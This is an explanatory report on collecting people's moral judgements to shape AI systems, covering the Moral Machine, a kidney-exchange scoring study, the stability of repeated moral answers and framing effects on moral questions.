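# Asking people for moral judgements to build AI ethics: how stable the answers are and how the question shapes them

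## How are people's moral judgements collected and used to build AI systems?

Moral preference elicitation is the practice of asking people for moral judgements or preferences, for example through a survey, choice task or interview, and using their answers to shape how an AI system behaves. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have tried it on driverless cars, kidney allocation, food-donation transport, antimicrobial drugs and the fairness of algorithms.

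Asking the public to judge concrete cases looks like a way around the problems of programming a moral theory into a machine. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out that ethicists support many different moral theories, that nobody has a good argument for programming in only one of them, and that the theories are too vague to implement anyway.

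Researchers usually choose scenarios, ask people to judge them, fit a statistical model to the answers (or simply count votes), and build the result into a system. One running example here is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asked visitors who should die when a driverless car cannot save everyone. The other is the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues, who collected answers between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. Both are old by AI standards, but later studies still use much the same design.

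### Choosing the scenarios

A survey needs cases that differ in a short list of features, and someone has to choose them. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) chose nine themselves: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. They also left out uncertainty. Every character in their accidents is identified with complete certainty as an adult, a child or a dog, and every death is certain too. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say the project would have been unmanageable otherwise.

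Freedman and colleagues had members of the public propose which patient attributes a kidney exchange should consider. A kidney exchange is a scheme for patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. These patients can trade donors with one another, and a computer searches for the set of trades that gives the most patients a transplant. Often several sets are equally large, so the exchange needs a way to choose between them. The researchers asked 100 people, recruited through the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age received the most support, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against). Having dependents came fourth (18 for, 5 against),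 and the researchers dropped it.

The wording of the question probably influenced which attributes people named, even though asking them looks more democratic than using a list written by researchers. The instructions gave age as an example of an attribute, and Freedman and colleagues concede that this probably led more people to name it. They also suspect that 30 people might have favoured considering criminal records if asked directly, whereas only 9 suggested it unprompted.

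### Putting the question

Both projects used pairwise comparisons, in which people see two cases and say which should be preferred. They also used forced choice, so people could not treat the cases equally, abstain or say "I cannot decide".

A visitor to the Moral Machine saw pictures of two outcomes of the same accident and clicked on the one they preferred. Each outcome spared one group of one to five characters and killed the other. A session had 13 accidents, one wholly random and two on each of six dimensions (gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number). The software also varied at random who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million different accidents were possible. Awad and colleagues gathered 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

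The Moral Machine had so many possible accident scenarios that a visitor would almost never see the same one twice. This suits a study of many dimensions at once, but it makes the Moral Machine a one-shot survey, which asks each person each question only once. Its forty million answers therefore contain almost no information about whether people would give the same answer again.

The kidney survey was small by comparison and covered every possible pair of patients. The researchers gave each of the three chosen attributes two alternatives: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs in random order. They finished the whole survey in seven minutes on average, which is at most 15 seconds per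 pair. For half of them, the researchers swapped which patient appeared at the top of the screen. This balances out any effect of screen position across the group, but it can't show whether a particular person would have chosen differently if the positions had been reversed, because each person saw only one arrangement of each pair.

### Turning answers into scores

When scenarios differ in several features at once, it is hard to tell from a count of votes which feature influenced people's choices. If visitors spare a young woman who is crossing legally over an old man who is jaywalking, the reason could be her age, her sex or the traffic light. The standard way to separate these effects is conjoint analysis, which market researchers also use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. The researcher varies all the features randomly and independently, so that over many cases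 the effects of the other features average out. The effect of age is then the probability that people spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

Awad and colleagues found a difference of 0.49 for age, which means that visitors spared the young in roughly three out of four choices when the young and the old were on opposite sides of the accident. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Preferences for women, the fit and people of higher status were weaker. Among single characters, visitors most favoured the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman.

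Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, no split by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and countries with French influence. The visitors had selected themselves, so they were not a representative sample of the public, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the figures as decisive.

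Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into scores and comes originally from the analysis of contests between players. Each patient *i* gets a positive score *p*, and the model gives the chance that a person prefers patient *i* to patient *j* as

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Only the ratios matter; doubling every score changes nothing. A computer looks for the scores whose predicted percentages come closest to the observed ones. From 8,092 comparisons the researchers obtained these scores for the eight patients:

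| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Put the top two into the formula and the first wins 1 / 1.236 of the time, or about 81%.

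Researchers often go one step further and build the score out of the features, so that the model can also judge patients whom nobody was asked about. Each feature gets a weight, the weighted features add up to a total *s*, and *p* is *e* raised to the power *s*. The chance of choosing *i* over *j* then depends only on the gap between the totals:

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

In an invented example, the formula gives a weight of 0.10 to each year of life that a transplant would bring and 0.40 to each dependent. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, for a score of 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependents, for a score of 1.0 plus 0.8, or 1.8. A's score is 0.2 higher, so the formula predicts that people choose A about 55% of the time. If the weight per dependent were 0.50, the two patients would tie.

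That 55% could reflect disagreement between people with firm views, with 55 in 100 always choosing A and the other 45 always choosing B. It could also reflect wavering within each person, if each of the 100 would choose A 55% of the time. A model that pools one answer from each person gives the same score in both cases.

The adding-up is also an assumption, since it treats the step from 5 years gained to 10 as worth the same as the step from 25 to 30. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in 2024 about who should get a kidney, and 10 of them used cut-offs or other rules that do not fit a straight line.

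Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same mathematics to abstract principles in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They took 11 principles that recur in published AI ethics guidelines, such as privacy, transparency and dignity, and showed each participant 11 pairs of imaginary AI systems. Each system had four of the principles, and participants chose which system they would prefer for a medical diagnosis, a loan application or a course of study. Privacy had the highest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Solidarity, the zero point of the scale, came last, just below sustainability.

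The ranking makes people's preferences look clearer than they are. A gap of 0.226 means that people would choose a system with privacy over an otherwise identical one with solidarity about 56% of the time. The average also hides differences among participants, whom Carroll and colleagues sorted into four groups by pattern of choice. The largest group, 47% of the sample, showed almost no preference among the principles except a slight one for responsibility. They call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to look after such things. People who clicked in a hurry or wavered from one pair to the next would also produce flat weights. Preferences also varied by setting. Justice and fairness ranked first for loans, and avoiding harm became more important in medicine.

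### Building the result into a system

The Nature paper on the Moral Machine presented its results as information for policymakers. LaCroix (2022) reports in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that Edmond Awad has called the original purpose purely descriptive. But an overlapping team had already used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to build a program that decides what a car should do in an accident, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). The program learns a model of each visitor's preferences and merges these models into one. When the car faces an accident, the program predicts how the visitors as a whole would rank the available outcomes and applies a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, for the kind of model they used, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. All the common rules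 accept the outcome with the highest typical score, so the program only has to find that one.

The vote was meant as a last resort, for accidents in which every technical solution has failed and the law does not settle the matter. Still, the program would decide what to do in accidents that no visitor had ever seen, based on a few dozen clicks or fewer from each visitor.

Freedman and colleagues used their scores more narrowly. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, and only then uses the scores to choose among solutions of that size. They had never asked anyone whether two young patients should come before three old ones, and they thought it wrong to use the scores to decide such a question. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary program and the new one each matched about 61.7% of pairs. The ordinary program treated all eight kinds of patient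 alike, while the new one matched the top-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring kind. Almost all of this difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those where the patient has type O.

The size of the scores made little difference. A score of 1 against 0.236 means that people very often choose the first patient, not that saving that patient is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues had criticised the kidney weights for this reason. So Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with eight evenly spaced numbers in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. Errors in the exact scores may therefore be harmless here, but anything that swaps two patients in the ranking would change who gets a kidney. Freedman and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and did not recommend their weights for real use. They said that a working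 exchange would need to consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addressed the fact that people's preferences differ.

A third kind of system learns from written situations with moral labels. ETHICS, a collection that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality, and developers use it to test whether a language model can predict the labels. Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues put online in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgements, many of them by crowd workers. A visitor typed in a situation and the model returned a verdict such as "it's rude". Developers of chat assistants have since moved to asking people which of two whole responses is better, and a formula of the Bradley-Terry type converts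 the choices into a training signal.

All such tests share a limit that LaCroix describes for Lourie and colleagues' earlier dataset of ethical dilemmas. A high score shows that the model predicts how people label a situation on average, but not that those people are right.

### What the answers are for

Builders want at least three different things from these surveys, and the papers do not always keep them apart.

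The most modest aim is to predict what the public will accept. This is mostly the aim of Awad and colleagues, who argue that citizens will not buy driverless cars if they reject the rules inside them, however good the ethicists' reasons. A German ethics commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues take the Moral Machine results to suggest that a government with such a rule should prepare for a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, though they say public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy. Carroll and colleagues have a similar but commercial aim, which is to learn which principles would make people use a product. For this purpose, an answer is good if it matches how people later react, even if the reaction is prejudiced.

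A bolder aim is to treat the answers as evidence of what is right. Freedman and colleagues place their method in a tradition that treats voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth, and Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Vincent Conitzer and others that individual moral mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate". LaCroix objects that this approach uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts and infers what ought to happen from what people think. The voting argument also depends on people's mistakes pointing in different directions, so that averaging cancels them out. If the wording of a question pushes most people the same way, collecting more answers will not remove the error.

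A survey may instead be meant to give people a say in how a system works, because those it affects should have one. Keswani and colleagues trace much of the research to this idea. The choice of respondents then matters far more than it does for prediction. Visitors to a viral website and workers on an online labour platform are not the patients on a waiting list whom a system would affect. The recorded answers must also be ones that people would stand by, since an answer someone would take back the next day does little to give them a say.

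### The assumption behind the method

Whichever aim they have, builders usually treat a person's single answer as a report of a value the person held before the question and will still hold afterwards. Keswani and colleagues point out that standard elicitation assumes stable preferences. Freedman and colleagues recognised the difficulty, writing that human moral judgements are inconsistent "within and across individuals". The makers of the Moral Machine also recognised it, at least after two psychologists, Bigman and Gray, obtained different results by adding an option to treat lives equally. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues allow that the two methods may measure one stable set of preferences, or may bring out different parts of preferences that are fragmented and not yet settled.

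Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most common answer. Someone who picks patient A seven times out of ten has a stability of 70%. With two options, stability cannot fall below 50%. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same options in different words. An order effect is a change caused by the order in which questions or options appear. Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking of the options. For example, a person who chooses patient A over patient B when comparing them side by side should also rate A higher when judging each patient alone.

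## Do people give the same answer when the same question is asked again?

Asking the same people the same question again would test this assumption. Psychologists routinely do this when they develop a questionnaire, and they call the match between a person's answers on two occasions test-retest reliability. Researchers who survey moral preferences for AI have mostly skipped this step. One team that did repeat its questions about pairs of kidney patients found that people almost always gave the same answer when one patient had a clearly better claim. For pairs that people disagreed about, between one in ten and one in seven answers differed from the person's usual answer.

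### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the same kidney patients up to 20 times in two weeks. Participants came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They completed up to ten sessions, on five days a week. In each session they saw 60 pairs of invented patients and had to choose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney.

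The team ran the study twice. In Study One the patients differed in how much life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. In Study Two they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, hours of work they could do afterwards, and weight.

Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers designed three of them so that nearly everyone would agree, and three so that people would disagree. They swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features to make the pairs harder to recognise. Each session also had two attention checks, in which the transplant would supposedly shorten one patient's life by years. They excluded any session in which the participant failed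 a check.

Study One recruited 30 people, but its results cover only the 19 who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions. The corresponding number in Study Two was 52 out of 82.

In one of the divisive pairs in Study Two, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Patient A received 52.9% of all answers, and participants gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time on average. The six pairs that were meant to divide people came out as follows (the last column is 100 minus the one before it):

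| Pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Response stability | Answers that depart from the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, first | 92.0% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Study One, second | 92.1% | 93.9% | 6.1% |
| Study One, third | 59.0% | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Study Two, first | 63.2% | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| Study Two, second | 52.9% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| Study Two, third | 71.9% | 87.9% | 12.1% |

Two of the Study One pairs turned out not to be divisive at all, so only the other four count as controversial.

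On the easy pairs, stability was about 99% in both studies. But if 99% of all answers favour one patient, individuals can't have changed their answers often. The controversial pairs are more informative, because an even split can come from people who disagree firmly or from people who change their answers. On these pairs, many people chose A on some days and B on others, so some of the apparent disagreement in a survey that asks each question only once comes from individuals whose own answers vary.

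Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. But on each of the three controversial pairs, many people were perfectly stable (20, 15 and 23 people), while a few were close to 50%. These counts are approximate, since their table adds up to 55 people rather than 52. Accidental choices probably explain little of the inconsistency, because people had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

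In their abstract, Boerstler and colleagues write that people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time, but the highest figure in their tables is 14.2%. The version published in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on AI and ethics has the same abstract and the same Study Two results. In the discussion section of both versions, they give the range as 10 to 15%, which fits the tables. They don't explain the 18%. The spread they quote beside it, plus or minus 14 to 15 points, matches the tables, so the 18% may be a slip or a leftover from an earlier analysis, though this is a guess. (The discussion has a smaller slip, giving the pair with 86.4% stability an instability of 14.6% instead of 13.6%.) The safer range to quote is 10 to 14%.

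### When people waver

Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people change their answers because they hurry. In Study Two, stability averaged 93.1% over all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% over those that took at least nine seconds, a difference small enough to be chance. On the three controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds) than over answers that matched it (6 seconds). This comparison pools everyone's answers, so part of the gap could come from people who answer slowly and also change their answers often. In Study Two, people who took longer on a controversial pair were slightly less stable on it (a correlation of −0.16), and in Study One there was no significant link.

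Six and eight seconds are both short times for deciding who gets a kidney. The data suggest that the quickest answers were no less stable than the rest, but they can't show how stable people's answers would be after several minutes' thought.

The number of differences between the patients doesn't seem to affect stability much either. One of the easy pairs in Study Two differed in all five features, as the three controversial pairs did, yet its stability was 99.0%. In Study One, pairs with three differences were less stable than pairs with four. The researchers acknowledge that six repeated pairs in each study are too few for a proper test.

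Participants changed their answers more often when the two patients were close by the participant's own standards. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then used those weights to score each patient. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The link remained after the researchers accounted for some people being steadier than others in general.

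This fits the everyday idea of a close call, and I expect it is true, but part of the correlation comes from the method. The researchers estimated each person's weights from all of their answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If someone chose A ten times and B ten times, those answers would pull the model towards weights that make the two patients equal. The study also shows only a correlation, because the researchers didn't deliberately make choices harder to see whether people wavered more.

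To compare answers beyond the six repeated pairs, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, then used every model to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, so people seemed to agree with themselves only a little more than with strangers.

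That comparison overstates how inconsistent people are. Each model of a single session rested on about 60 answers, while the models of different people drew on all of a person's sessions and so contained less error. To gauge the error, the researchers simulated a participant who always follows the same fixed list of rules. Even this participant's models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, so real inconsistency can account for about nine of the twenty points of disagreement. The researchers take the nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session, but someone who keeps the same weights and wavers on close calls could produce the same drop.

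### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Boerstler and colleagues warn that findings about choosing which patient gets a kidney may not carry over to moral questions about whether to act at all. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this second kind of question with six sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming some people would save others. In one, a man can push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car that will otherwise kill five people. In another, a woman can flip a switch to divert poisonous gas from five workers into a room with one.

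Participants rated the same six dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart, with only the characters' names changed. Each time, they rated whether the character should take the action on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle.

Between the first and second rounds, an average of 14% of the 288 participants crossed the midpoint, changing their minds about whether the character should act. The share was lowest, at 8%, for the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient to give organs to five others, and highest, at 20%, for the gas case. Between the second and third rounds, an average of 12% of the remaining 241 participants crossed the midpoint.

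Most of these crossings were more than small adjustments around the middle. The average crossing in the first week covered 3.6 points, on a scale where the largest possible move is 6. About another 11% of ratings moved onto or off "Neither". The crossings came from many participants rather than a few erratic ones, with 54% crossing on at least one of the six dilemmas and most of those on only one.

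Sacrificial dilemmas are designed to be hard, so people might waver on them more than on ordinary moral questions. In a master's thesis on the same data, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared the dilemmas with moral questionnaires. One of these, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, asks people how far they agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren reanalysed the answers of 127 people who had filled it in three times for another study. Over the first two and a half years, 13 to 20% of them switched between agreeing and disagreeing, depending on the topic, and over the following year 10 to 15% did. The rate of switching on the dilemmas falls in the middle of that range.

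Psychologists usually report test-retest reliability as a correlation, where 1 means the first round of ratings predicts the second perfectly and 0 means it does not predict it at all. For the dilemmas, the correlation was 0.66 in the first week and 0.74 in the second. For the questionnaires Rehren compared, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.87. Many psychologists accept anything above 0.70, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out this is only a convention.

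A correlation can also miss changes in people's answers that a builder needs to know about. If every participant moved two points in the same direction, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though many people would have changed sides. Correlations are also hard to compare across studies. Helzer and colleagues also found 0.66 in a 2017 study of sacrificial dilemmas, but they averaged each person's answers over five dilemmas before calculating the correlation, which smooths out some of the wavering. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong instead averaged six separate correlations.

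### How to read a stability score

Random answers score well above zero on response stability, and their average score depends on how many times the researcher asks the question. Someone who flips a coin for every answer and is asked twice will give the same answer both times in half of cases, which scores 100%, and two different answers in the other half, which scores 50%. Their average is 75%. Over ten repeats, the coin-flipper scores 50% only if the answers split five to five, which happens about a quarter of the time. Any other split scores higher, and the average is about 62%. Over 20 repeats it is about 59%.

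An average of 75% in a two-session study is therefore no better than chance, while the same average over ten sessions is well above it. Scores from studies with different numbers of repeats aren't directly comparable.

People can also mistake the score for the chance that someone will repeat an answer. Suppose a person picks their usual patient 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that they pick this patient in both of two sessions is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 74%. The chance that they pick the other patient both times is 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%. That leaves a 24% chance that their two answers differ, which is much higher than their "instability" of 14%.

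For a whole group the rate is somewhat lower than 24%, because the average mixes people who never change their answer with people who change it often. Applying the same formula to the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report gives roughly 17 to 20% for the three controversial pairs in Study Two. This range is the one to compare with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14%, which already comes from comparing two sessions. The comparison is still loose, because people could answer "Neither" to a dilemma but had to choose a kidney patient.

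The score also ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses A for five sessions, thinks it over and chooses B for the next five has a stability of 50%, and so does someone who alternates every day, although the first person changed their answer once and the second nine times. A high score may also be misleading, because a person who recognises a question may repeat their earlier answer just to seem consistent. Swapping the patients around and renaming the characters makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

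Whether it matters that 10 or 20% of answers change depends on what the answers are for. Boerstler and colleagues think a one-shot survey is good enough where 80 to 90% stability is acceptable, or where the right choice is obvious to most people, but that kidney allocation is too serious to rely on one. Rehren reports that some philosophers are less worried. One of them, Joanna Demaree-Cotton, has written that she might accept being wrong in a fifth of her moral judgements. Rehren replies that we would not tolerate such an error rate in science, where the stakes are often lower. If the answers are meant as evidence of what is right, the problem is hard to avoid, because two opposite verdicts on the same case can't both be correct.

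### Who took part, and for how long

The kidney samples are small, so the margins of error are wide. With 52 people and a spread of about 14 points, the margin of error on an average of 86% is about four points either way. For the 19 people in Study One, it is about seven points. The finding about controversial cases rests on only four pairs, all of which the researchers had picked to divide people. But the result does not seem to be due to small samples alone, since Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found an average instability of 6 to 20% among 404 people.

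Dropout is a bigger worry. More than a third of the recruits in both kidney studies answered too few questions to be included. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong started with 461 people and had lost almost half by the third round, because people did not return or failed an attention check. Such losses are common in repeated surveys. In *Moral expansiveness short form*, a study of a questionnaire about how widely people extend moral concern, 313 of 584 participants came back after five weeks.

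If the people who dropped out were less careful or less interested than those who stayed, the published figures overstate how consistent the public is. The figures could also understate it, because six hundred choices between kidney patients are far more tedious than a normal survey, and boredom may have made the people who stayed less consistent.

All the respondents were lay people with nothing at stake. Boerstler and colleagues drew theirs mainly from the United States, and say that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often, and for different reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants were 95% British and 70% women. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that expertise solves the problem, because other researchers have found that irrelevant factors sway professional philosophers too, but they did not retest any experts. A transplant surgeon who has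 made such decisions for years may well have firmer views than someone who came across the question on Prolific.

The gaps between sessions were also short, at a few days for the kidney choices and about a week for the dilemmas. A short gap leaves little time for people's values to change and makes it easier to remember the previous answer. Both should make answers more stable, yet people still wavered. Longer gaps may not increase the wavering much. The questionnaire answers that Rehren reanalysed reversed about as often over two and a half years as the dilemma ratings did in a week. In *Moralized Rationality*, a study of how far people treat reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter, the correlation between two rounds was 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after four. If slow moral change caused most of the wavering, the longer gaps should have produced more of it. But both results come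 from questionnaires about general attitudes, and choices between particular patients may change differently over the years.

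## How much does the wording of a moral question change the answer?

In the studies of repetition, people answered the same question each time, apart from new names and a reshuffled layout. Psychologists have also kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the words. Their best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. People had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

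- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

A second group read about the same disease and chose between these:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

A and C have the same outcome, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the first group favoured A, and only 22% of the second group favoured C. A government that ran only one of these surveys would conclude that the public prefers the certain option by more than two to one, or the gamble by more than three to one, depending on whether it ran the first or the second.

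### How large the effect is on average

Psychologists call this switch between gains and losses valence framing. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments on it with 49,564 participants. It included a study only if both wordings gave the options the same expected outcome. The average effect was *d* = 0.50 across the studies that showed the two wordings to different groups.

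*d* is the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread within a group. Suppose the answers follow a normal curve and we draw one person at random from each group. With no framing effect, the person from the first group scores higher half the time. With a *d* of 0.50, the person whose wording favours an option scores higher on it about 64% of the time. On a yes-or-no question that would otherwise split people evenly, the same *d* means roughly 60% say yes under one wording and 40% under the other. The original disease result corresponds to a *d* of 1.2 to 1.4, so this famous example is more than twice as strong as the average effect.

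The average is probably too high. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies with weak effects were oddly rare, and that many results were just past the threshold for statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that journals rejected weak results or that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results looked strong enough. The team corrected for this with a procedure that adds hypothetical missing studies until the results spread evenly around their average. It added 93, and *d* fell to 0.22. The 64% then becomes 56%, and the split of 60 to 40 becomes about 54 to 46. The correction assumes that unpublished studies explain the whole imbalance. If the small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as stronger wording, 0.22 is too low.

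Small shifts matter most when opinion is closely divided. A change in wording that moves answers by a *d* of 0.22 could overturn a majority of up to about 59%, and a *d* of 0.50 could overturn one of up to about 69%. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, one patient in a divisive pair received 52.9% of the answers. Even the smaller effect would be enough to reverse that result, though nobody has tested those pairs for framing. A majority of 80% would fall to about 73% with the smaller effect and 63% with the larger.

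McDonald and colleagues also checked whether the effect depended on the kind of question or participant. These are their averages before the correction:

| Comparison | First group of results | Second group of results | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake / no lives at stake | 0.51 | 0.43 | No |
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 | 0.53 | No |
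| Students / other people | 0.52 | 0.46 | No |
| Online / in person | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

The last row matters for AI ethics because researchers recruit most of their respondents online, and they can't expect online recruitment to make the problem better or worse. The team could not test for a difference between men and women because too many studies left out the numbers.

The evidence covers a narrow range of scenarios. Of the 243 effects in the comparison of scenarios, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from versions with a different catastrophe or a different number of lives, and only 36 from everything else. If every effect counts equally, the averages in the table imply a *d* of about 0.3 for those 36. This figure is rough because the team's method gives some effects more weight than others, but it suggests that 0.50 is a poor guess for a moral question unlike the disease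 problem.

The disease problem also may not ask for a moral judgement, since it asks which programme people "favor". McDonald and colleagues' own rules exclude studies that ask only for a choice or preference. Demaree-Cotton (2014) left the problem out of her review, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, for this reason.

Results varied widely between studies, more than chance would explain. Given McDonald and colleagues' estimate of that variation, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to above 1. Researchers therefore can't correct a survey result by subtracting a standard amount for framing.

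Studies of trolley problems also disagree about whether wording matters. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of the research, describes a 1993 experiment by Petrinovich and colleagues. Half the participants read that throwing a switch would result in one death and doing nothing in five deaths. The other half read that throwing the switch would save five people and doing nothing would save one. The wording changed people's answers in two separate samples, of 361 and 60 people, and the reviewer calls the effects quite large. But *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a more recent study of the classic trolley dilemma with 1,040 participants, found that wording made no significant difference to people's choices. A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, should detect an effect of 0.22 about eight times in ten, so the effect in this dilemma may be smaller than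 that.

These doubts are more about the size of framing effects than about whether they exist. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2025) writes that framing research still looks solid, while there have been spectacular failures to replicate research on priming, the supposed power of barely noticeable cues to change people's judgements.

### "Should", "acceptable" and "you"

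Survey authors must also choose a moral term, such as "acceptable" or "obligatory", and some terms are stronger than others. Demaree-Cotton tabulates results from a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello on two versions of the trolley problem. Among people who read the switch case first, 94% said that turning the trolley was morally acceptable, but only 34% said that it was obligatory. For pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, the figures were 46% and 3%.

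"Acceptable" and "obligatory" mean different things, so someone can consistently call an action acceptable but not obligatory, and the gap between the two answers isn't a framing effect. The wording can still mislead builders, because a question about what a car "should" do could mean what it must do, what it may do, or what would be best. If 94% of people think an action is allowed and 34% think it is required, a rule that forces every car to take it goes beyond what most of them said.

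The choice between words seems to matter less when they are closer in meaning. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave online participants 15 short moral scenarios and asked whether the act in each was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each participant saw only one of the four words. People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the differences were small.

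A bigger change is to ask what people would do or choose instead of what is right. Demaree-Cotton suspects that framing changes answers about choices and preferences more than answers about right and wrong. The two kinds of question can also lead a carmaker to opposite designs. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect the passengers.

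Part of that conflict comes from point of view, since people who think about buying a car picture themselves inside it. Experiments with older dilemmas have varied point of view more directly, by describing the person who must act as either "you" or a named stranger. In a 2008 trolley experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 65% of people said "you" may kill one person to save five, while 90% said "John" may.

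In 2013, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich tested a case in which a traveller can shoot one captive so that the others go free. The traveller was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. Among people with no training in philosophy, 19% said that "you" are obligated to shoot, compared with 53% for "Jim". Professional philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim".

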